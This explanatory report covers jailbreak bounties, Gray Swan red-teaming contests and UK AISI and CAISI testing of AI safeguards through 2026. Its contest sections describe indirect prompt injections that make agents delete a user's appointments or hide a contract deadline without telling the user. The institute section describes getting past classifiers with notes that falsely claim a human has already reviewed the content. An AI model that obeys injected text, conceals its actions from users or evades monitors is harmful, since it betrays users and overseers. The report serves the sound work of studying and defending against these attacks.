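Anthropic's May 2025 bounty ended after a few days, and on 22 May the company moved its participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. By March 2026 this testing had become permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes an "ongoing" programme on HackerOne for models with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are stricter safeguards for models that might help someone make weapons capable of mass casualties.

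Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a confidential set of biology questions. People can apply at any time. Accepted applicants get free access to a special version that always has the same model and classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public one, so they don't have to arrange access again after each release. Anthropic also uses their attacks to check whether its monitoring detects them, and it wants the programme to be the main place for reporting jailbreaks that are already circulating publicly.

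Anthropic also lists the bounty among the measures it takes to meet its ASL-3 safety standard, alongside classifiers and checks on users. This gives the company a reason to keep the bounty going that it never had with a one-off event, although it wrote the standard and can revise it.

Repeated campaigns also let Anthropic improve the rules. It moved money from partial successes to universal ones and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail, which gave people a reason to continue past the 50% threshold. It also stopped giving out general API credits, because some people could use them for other work. When counting queries, Cunningham and colleagues excluded anyone whose requests the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since such people might not have been attacking the system.

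OpenAI first ran its bio bug bounties as separate events. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for the user, to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set a similar challenge for GPT-5. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten questions answered with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI had already released both models when it invited people to attack them.

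For its GPT-5.5 bounty in April 2026, OpenAI kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions to five. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that worked on all five biology questions in a new conversation without triggering OpenAI's moderation. Only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, was in scope.

These conditions make a jailbreak more like an ordinary bug report, because staff can paste the prompt into an empty chat and see whether it works. The conditions also exclude attacks that build up to a harmful request over several messages, as some participants did in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. OpenAI promised its full prize only to the first success, while Anthropic pays for each new one, so OpenAI's participants had less reason to look for another jailbreak once somebody had won.

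Fewer questions may also have made the prize easier to win. If a prompt had an independent 60% chance of getting an answer to each question, it would succeed on all ten 0.6% of the time and on all five about 8% of the time. The five questions could have been harder, though, and Anthropic's results show that difficulty varies a lot between questions.

OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers" and reviewed new applications. The *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* had asked for experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Vetting reduces the chance of training or paying someone dangerous, but it excludes skilled attackers who have no credentials. Anthropic's open demonstration did not vet participants.

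On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants to the GPT-5.5 round didn't have to apply again. The announcement gave no results from that round or the earlier ones, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had won or why OpenAI raised the reward.

### What the prices mean

OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, which still excludes jailbreaks. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) offered payments for hijacking its AI agents, extracting confidential information such as a model's hidden reasoning, and evading account bans. It might pay for other flaws if they led directly to harm and had "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The first bounty, three years earlier, had also required that flaws be directly fixable.

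Because models behave unpredictably, the rules require an attack that hijacks an agent through instructions hidden in a web page to work at least half the time to qualify. This spares staff from investigating flukes, but it can exclude serious attacks. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet someone who could make 22 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

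Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, put the top payment in this public programme at $7,500. OpenAI was then offering up to $100,000 for conventional security flaws, having raised the limit from $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the maximum with bonuses was $172,000 by November 2026.

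OpenAI's maximum payment for a security flaw, $172,000, is more than three times the $50,000 it offers for a universal biology jailbreak, but that maximum is for an exceptional finding and includes bonuses. A more typical critical flaw in ChatGPT earns a base payment of up to $30,000, less than the jailbreak prize. The maximum payments therefore don't show that OpenAI cares more about protecting its servers than about preventing biological weapons.

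The size of a bounty is a poor guide to a developer's priorities. A bounty has to persuade someone to find a flaw and report it, so the right amount depends on how long the work takes and what else the finder could do with the flaw. Criminals will buy a way into a company's servers, for example, but a biology jailbreak may have far fewer buyers. A developer also pays only when somebody succeeds, so a $50,000 prize that nobody wins costs it little beyond staff time and computing.

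Total payments give a better idea of what participants could expect. The 2024 bounty paid about $92,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or roughly $20 an hour, excluding the almost $3,000 that Anthropic paid people to fill in surveys. The public demonstration paid about $15 an hour. Most participants must have earned much less, since a few people won most or all of the money. Few people with these skills would work for these average rates alone, so curiosity and reputation were probably a large part of the reward.

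How OpenAI treats returning participants is a clearer sign of its priorities. Its security bounty now has five loyalty tiers with larger bonuses at the higher ones, extra pay for good reports, and separate funds for testing new features. OpenAI also topped up some rewards from the month before the increase. The July announcement of the biology programme included nothing comparable, although that programme depends on a much smaller group of people.

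### What carries over between models

Both companies keep their participants from one model to the next. Neither has published how many people return or whether returning participants find more jailbreaks than newcomers, which would show whether the programmes are building skill or only keeping people enrolled.

The test materials have carried over better. For the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking schemes, for practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the submissions. Practicing on old questions teaches people what counts as a serious jailbreak without letting them prepare answers to the new ones.

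Past attacks also help developers design new defences. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had never used in training to compare classifier designs, including the combination of probe and classifier that became the production system. The programme's terms allow Anthropic to keep and use participants' data indefinitely. Stored attacks can't replace regular human testing, which Cunningham and colleagues recommend because developers who rely only on automated tests may end up with defences that fit those tests too closely.

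Bounty participants found at least one high-risk vulnerability in each of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, which guarded models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that bounties kept turning up vulnerabilities through several model upgrades. It is harder to judge whether they still do for the stronger models of 2026, because neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's July announcement gives the number of jailbreaks found.

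Participants can't fill that gap. Anthropic lets them say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need its permission to describe any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. Someone who becomes very good at this work may therefore have only their membership to show another developer. By contrast, Anthropic published the names of the people who beat its 2025 demonstration.

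## Public jailbreak competitions, 2024 to 2026

Unlike a bounty, a public competition lets people attack several developers' models under the same rules, and the organisers publish many of the results. HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, drew more than 2,800 people, who wrote over 600,000 prompts, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). Participants tried to override a language model's instructions and make it produce a particular output.

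Gray Swan turned such contests into a regular event. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, two professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded the company in 2023, according to a profile in Forbes' Bosnian edition, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Its first contest opened on 7 September 2024, with 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts. In late October the company launched the Arena, a permanent platform where people could keep attacking the models after the contest ended.

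Fredrikson, now Gray Swan's chief executive, told Fortune that, among those early models, open ones from Chinese developers often broke within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually break them within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

By December 2026 the Arena had hosted 19 contests and 8.5 million conversations with 147 models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the company had paid more than $1 million in prizes.

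### The agent challenge of 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in a contest on AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 tasks with simulated tools such as a calendar or a patient database. In each task, participants had to make an agent break one of its rules. For example, one agent that sold insulin could charge no more than $35 a vial, and participants tried to make it knowingly charge $350.

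Participants talked to the agent directly in some tasks but could use only indirect prompt injection in others. For instance, they tried to make the calendar agent delete the user's appointments by writing the description of a local event that the agent would find in its search results.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* released new tasks each week and gave the models code names taken from stars. The rules banned automated tools and attempts to identify the models, and required participants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest. Half of the $171,800 prize fund went to the people who broke the most combinations of model and task. Gray Swan set aside $5,000 for newcomers. It set aside another $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused, since a model could otherwise do very well by refusing almost everything.

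Software judged each attack immediately. Depending on the task, it checked whether the agent had used the forbidden tool, had three language models vote on whether the attack had succeeded in the conversation, or did both. Participants who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at UK AISI, which was also the competition's main sponsor. Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April, four days before the competition ended, that the US AI Safety Institute had joined as a judge.

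The automated judges wrongly accepted some attacks, so the published number of successes is somewhat too high. Zou and colleagues reviewed a sample of accepted attacks and found several that technically met the task's criteria but not its intent. One participant, who had to get an agent to write in French against its instructions, had it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. Another convinced the insulin agent that the drug was ten times as concentrated as usual, which made the high price seem fair.

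### One contest, two success rates

The results that Gray Swan (2025) published for each model add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, a rate of about 3.5%. The prize fund works out to $2.76 per success. That is far less than Anthropic's 2024 bounty for a universal jailbreak, but a success in the Arena was a much smaller achievement, since it meant only that one agent had broken one rule once.

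The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported that attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average. This figure comes from Zou and colleagues, who give averages of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect ones and 12.7% for both together. The 12.7% can't be the share of all attempts that succeeded, because attempts against even the most vulnerable model in the contest succeeded only 6.49% of the time.

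Zou and colleagues don't explain how they weighted their average, but they probably calculated a success rate for each task and then averaged those rates. Suppose participants succeed in 50 of 100 attempts at an easy task and 10 of 1,000 attempts at a hard one. Their overall success rate is 60 in 1,100, or 5.5%, but the average of the two tasks' rates is 25.5%. The contest rules made this kind of gap likely. A participant could score only once for each combination of model and task, so it made sense to leave an easy task after one success and spend most attempts on hard ones.

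Neither figure is a good measure of what a skilled and patient attacker could do. With 22 models and 44 tasks, there were 968 combinations to break. Five people tied for first place with 924 each, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. They had probably broken everything they could, since Gray Swan added two of the models late in the contest.

Attack success rates are more useful for comparing models that faced the same group of attackers. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 1.47% with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, and most often against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Every model failed every task at least once.

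### The benchmark

Zou and colleagues turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, a fixed test that they could run on other models. They filtered the attacks with a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and task, or 4,700 in all. When they tested 19 models, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of tasks with one attack per task, and most did so in nearly every task with ten.

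This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the benchmark consists of attacks that had already worked, and most of the 19 models had been in the contest. It also holds only about 107 attacks per task, so 100 attempts use almost all of them. The failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are more informative, because neither model had been in the contest.

Zou and colleagues put the cost of running the models in experiments with stored attacks at around $1,000, a tiny fraction of the prize fund. They planned to keep the leaderboard private so that developers couldn't tune their models to known attacks, and to add new attacks from later contests. However, the developers who had sponsored the prizes received the full set of attacks to test their next models.

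### The indirect prompt injection contests

In late 2025 Gray Swan ran a three-week contest on indirect prompt injection, with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues analysed it with staff from UK AISI and CAISI in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, which works out to an average of $4.63 in prize money per success.

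In most of the 41 scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the attacker planted text in a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user would miss the deadline without seeing anything wrong.

Participants broke all 13 models, but not equally often:

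| Model | Developer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% |

Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas even against the most robust models.

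These rates are a poor guide to attacks on real products. The organisers asked developers to turn off their classifiers and filters, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them easier to break. Attackers also had an unrealistic advantage, because they could read the user's conversation with the agent beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger.

### Which attacks carry over

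Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks carry over from robust models to weaker ones but not the other way round.

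Unfortunately, testers of future models need attacks to carry over in the opposite direction. The stored attacks worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because 344 of the attacks were selected for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for beating Gemini 3 Pro. Still, a large collection of attacks remained partly useful for at least one model generation.

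To keep the test current, Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and models. Gray Swan exceeded that schedule and had held six rounds by August 2026, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

CAISI helped design the analysis and received contest data, which it planned to use in its own security tests and in advice on later contests. UK AISI also received the full dataset. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reported that OpenAI later tried an automated attacker on a replica of the contest.

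### Whether more capable models are harder to break

Both research teams compared attack success rates against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In the injection contest, more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, with a correlation of −0.31. Capability would then account for about a tenth of the variation in attack success between models, but the correlation could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3).

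With only 13 models, though, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.55 to pass the usual test of significance, so the contest could have missed a moderate relationship between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were harder to break.

Other comparisons suggest that the developer's training matters more than a model's capability or size. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. In the 2025 agent challenge, GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but did slightly worse, with an attack success rate of 2.58% against 2.41%.

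In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported Gray Swan's latest results for indirect prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was now the most robust. Attackers who had 15 attempts compromised it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The gap between the most and least robust models has grown with each contest. The highest attack success rate was about four times the lowest in the spring of 2025, 17 times in the injection contest and 38 times in November 2026, when rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. The tasks and models changed each time, so these ratios are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that participants who want to help test the most robust models now fail far more often than before, while they can still find plenty of easy successes against weaker models.

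### From contestant to professional

Gray Swan also used its contests to recruit. The ten people with the most successes in the 2025 agent challenge could get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Neither organisation seems to have published how many of them it hired, so the evidence that contests produce professional testers is limited to individual cases.

The HackAPrompt paper lists at least one winner of the competition as an author, so at least one contestant went on to publish research. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Forbes profiled Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old who attempted more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. He already worked as a security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment and started jailbreaking models for fun.

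Few people could make a living from the prizes alone. In the month-long agent challenge, 161 people won money, and more than nine in ten participants won nothing. The top ten on the leaderboard took about $53,700, almost a third of the fund, and the highest earner among them made $9,262. The other 151 winners averaged about $780.

Private work probably offers better prospects. Gray Swan runs closed contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards. Participants are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. When Gray Swan redesigned the Arena in October 2026, it offered the best public contestants a way into this group. Contestants can therefore qualify for private work through their results, without the credentials that OpenAI asks for in its biology bounties.

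The new Arena also has training certificates and beginners' challenges that stay open between the main contests. Unlike most bounty participants, a contestant can show an employer a certificate or a place on a public leaderboard.

The contests depend heavily on a small number of people. In the injection contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models, and each of the four broadest came from a single person. One person's template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. If a few dozen such people lost interest, the Arena could find far fewer flaws even if it kept most of its members.

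### A shrinking pool

Gray Swan launched the redesigned Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people were now both able and willing to do this work. Fooling a chatbot had taken little more than skill with words, but attacking an agent requires setting up a test environment and finding a way to get the planted text to the agent. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's channel on Discord, a chat service. Their number had not fallen, but Fredrikson said it "definitely would be shrinking" without Gray Swan's work to keep them interested.

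A count of people in a chat channel says little about how many of them can break a current model. The contests give some idea of how many actually turned up:

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per person | Prize fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contest, autumn 2024 | 631 | About 100,000 | About 160 | $40,000 |
| Agent challenge, spring 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 900 | $171,800 |
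| Injection contest, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | About 585 | $40,000 |

The first and last of these contests offered the same prize money, but the last drew about a quarter fewer people, who each made almost four times as many attempts. This fits Fredrikson's account of a smaller and more committed group, but it isn't strong evidence, because the first contest benefited from novelty and its tasks were quite different. The agent challenge offered four times the money and attracted far more people than either, so some of those who stayed away in late 2025 may have lacked incentive rather than skill.

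Fredrikson said that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" at jailbreaking without years of experience. If he is right, training and larger prizes could rebuild the pool of skilled participants, and Gray Swan is now trying both. But competence may not be enough against the most robust models.

### Who pays for the results

The companies whose models are under attack pay for many of the prizes, and several of them are Gray Swan's customers. Forbes names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Anthropic proposed the first injection contest and made suggestions about its design and the resulting paper, which employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write. Reflection AI helped sponsor the October 2026 contest, in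 which its own model, Beam, was a target.

The design of the contests makes it hard to favour a sponsor. Participants don't know which model they are attacking, and in the injection contest each person saw the models under different random names. Software checks many of the results, and government staff judged the final appeals in the 2025 challenge. UK AISI and CAISI could use their data from the injection contest to look for errors in the published rates.

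Some partners have also done badly. Amazon helped design the injection scenarios, yet the stored attacks worked 51% of the time on its Nova 1 Premier model. Gray Swan developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia but reported that an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. The rankings therefore don't appear to have been bought, though there could still be subtler bias, for example in the choice of tasks.

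Sponsors have had more influence over what the public learns. After the 2025 agent challenge, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models because their developers asked it to. None of the seven was among the eight most robust models. The developers may have had an innocent reason, since several models in the contest were unreleased and a developer might not want to reveal a product before its launch. But people choosing between models could not use almost a third of the results.

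In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes safety results for 78 models by name. The company says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It may be better able to afford this now, because it raised $40 million from investors in 2026 and has about 20 large corporate customers. But it still depends on developers for business, so its independence will be better tested once a major customer objects to a result.

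Gray Swan's commercial interests also matter to participants. In the rules of the 2025 agent challenge, the company promised not to train its defences on their attacks. Forbes later reported that Gray Swan uses data from the Arena to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter it sells to companies. The promise may have applied only to that contest, or the policy may have changed since.

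## Testing by government institutes, 2023 to 2026

Government institutes, unlike Gray Swan, don't have to keep AI developers as customers, but they need developers' permission to test unreleased models and safeguards. Companies have given that permission through voluntary agreements.

The British institute originated in a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development surprised even the executives. That November he announced the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at a summit at Bletchley Park. By February 2024 UK AISI had begun testing models before release, and by May it had more than 30 researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

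The United States soon set up an AI Safety Institute too. In April 2024 UK AISI and the US institute agreed to test models together, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. By the end of the year they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Both institutes dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025, when the American one became CAISI, but their agreements remained in place. By September 2025 OpenAI had worked with the American institute for more than a year, so the arrangement began under the old name and the previous president. It still covered cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, which matter to national security regardless of a government's views on "AI safety", and it had recently expanded to include security flaws in OpenAI's products.

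### Access to the safeguards

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September 2025, give detailed accounts of the institutes' work. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short statement that refers readers to both. Most public information about these tests therefore comes from the companies whose safeguards the institutes broke.

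UK AISI started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototype safeguards, models with some guardrails removed and internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. The institute could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for harmful content. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack the others separately, and stopped its system from banning their accounts.

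Testers work faster when they can see the monitor's reasoning. An ordinary attacker whose prompt fails sees only a refusal, but a tester who can read the reasoning can find out what exposed the attack and change it. Anthropic similarly gave both institutes the scores its classifiers assigned to each attempt. If a new wording lowers the score, the tester knows it is an improvement even if the classifier still blocks it.

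Anthropic also supplied models with every level of protection, from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to progressively stronger safeguards. The testers had documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the specific requests that Anthropic prohibits. At critical stages they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's staff met UK AISI about once a week.

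Bounty hunters get much less help. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, participants attacked the guarded model from outside and earned little unless they succeeded. A salaried tester can spend weeks on an attack that may never work. Anthropic still wants both, because bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, and expert teams can use deep technical knowledge to find complicated flaws.

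Because the institutes have extra access, their results are a poor guide to what a criminal could do. OpenAI pointed out some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder to discover without its access and expertise. Developers still benefit from knowing about these failures, since attackers may eventually learn how a safeguard works.

Only governments had this access until 3 June 2026, when OpenAI began letting four private red-teaming organisations see the monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels while they attacked GPT-5.6. OpenAI prefers to work with the same organisations over many launches because they learn its rules and safeguards and don't have to start from scratch with each model. It hasn't published figures on how much faster experienced teams are, but the explanation is plausible and would apply equally to the government institutes.

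### Flaws and fixes

The fastest fix came after CAISI tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and found two flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. In certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's staff, who used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws, at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time.

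A conventional security tester might have dismissed those flaws as harmless, and a jailbreaker might never have noticed them. The fix was probably fast more because of the type of flaw than because of the relationship, since engineers can often close a conventional software hole quickly, while jailbreaks usually take longer.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described configuration mistakes in OpenAI's products that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI corrected these directly. Other reports led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI also measured its monitors against the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found, and UK AISI then attacked the improved version.

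According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger during these rounds. Towards the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak needed sophisticated techniques and would set off many warnings. UK AISI could ignore the warnings because OpenAI had suspended account bans, but a real attacker would probably lose the account before finishing. That protection would be weaker against someone who could keep opening new accounts.

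Government testers working with Anthropic found they could get past early classifiers by adding notes that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised the harmful exchange, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. It didn't describe the new design, which may have been the single classifier that Cunningham and colleagues published four months later. That classifier reads question and answer together and addresses the same weakness.

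The redesign is the best evidence that repeated testing achieves more than a single round before launch. A company that learns of a jailbreak the week before a release can do little more than patch it. Anthropic had given the institutes several versions over many months, so it had time to make a larger change and have them attack the result.

Repeated testing has not made new jailbreaks hard to find, however. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds with OpenAI in 2026 and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them, and did not appear to reduce the model's capabilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

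### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it reliably produces forbidden information that is about as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. The first took ten minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours. The UK government called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

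The two jailbreaks were similarly effective. The first model complied with 98% of harmful requests and the second with 89%. But the time needed also varied greatly between models of about the same age and between subjects, as Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, explained in a talk (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*):

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
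| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | About 5 hours | About 15 |

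The differences mostly reflect where developers have spent money and effort. Companies have built extra monitors for biology, and they can block many biological requests without inconveniencing many legitimate users. Other subjects may have no extra monitor. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the external safeguards and cheaply remove its trained refusals. The developer can't patch the downloaded copy.

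Greater capability alone doesn't seem to protect models much. When UK AISI analysed attacks from the 2025 agent challenge, capability accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in robustness, about the same share as in the later injection contest. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its monitor hasn't improved as much, for example when the model can read a language or code that the monitor can't.

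In May 2026, The New York Times reported that UK AISI's red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice. The model was probably GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

The earlier figure of more than seven hours was for biology, so the six hours for cybersecurity does not necessarily mean that safeguards got weaker. In 2025 UK AISI needed only ten minutes to break one well-defended model on requests outside biology. Cyber safeguards have therefore probably improved a good deal, though the figures come from different models and the ten-minute result may not have involved cybersecurity.

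Evidence about later models uses different measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, which didn't measure how long a human expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

FAR.AI measures the dollar cost of jailbreaking a model. It tested whether four leading models would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

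FAR.AI's result seems hard to reconcile with UK AISI breaking GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. The most likely explanation is that UK AISI could see how the safeguards worked. OpenAI had also blocked the jailbreaks UK AISI reported before launch, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger version. The two results suggest that the same model can seem very easy or very hard to jailbreak depending on what the tester knows.

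### Problems with counting hours

Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric". UK AISI used an attack that was already public to break the model in ten minutes, so that figure excludes the time someone else spent inventing the attack. The seven hours include the time spent developing a new one. Part of the 40-fold rise therefore reflects whether a ready-made attack was available.

The rise also rests on one result for each of two systems. Suppose that an expert has a constant chance per hour of breaking a system. If both systems were equally hard, the chance that the second would take at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r). Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so a gap that large would occur by luck about 2.3% of the time:

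1/(1 + 42) ≈ 0.023

So luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to about 1,600. Even this interval may overstate the improvement, because UK AISI presented the pair as an example of progress and may have picked one with an unusually large difference.

Attackers' improvement with practice distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress over his team's first two years, the attackers developed more sophisticated methods too. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a better-equipped team takes the same six hours as before, the safeguards must have improved. UK AISI could separate the two effects by having its current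 team attack an old system again, if the developer still had a working copy and the team didn't use any attacks it already knew.

A successful jailbreak is also weak evidence of actual harm. UK AISI warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. It expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But a novice could skip that work by using a jailbreak that an expert had published.

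A jailbreak that takes six hours to find can also do more harm as models improve. According to The New York Times, UK AISI found in the spring of 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours.

### Staff, money and consent

UK AISI had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding by May 2026. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British figure isn't for a single year, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the American institute clearly has much less to spend.

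Even UK AISI struggles to match AI companies' salaries. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reported that many had turned down pay packages worth millions to work there. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay for their whole careers. A tester who leaves for a developer may keep improving safeguards, but the government loses years of experience in breaking them, and the replacement has to learn on systems that are much harder to break.

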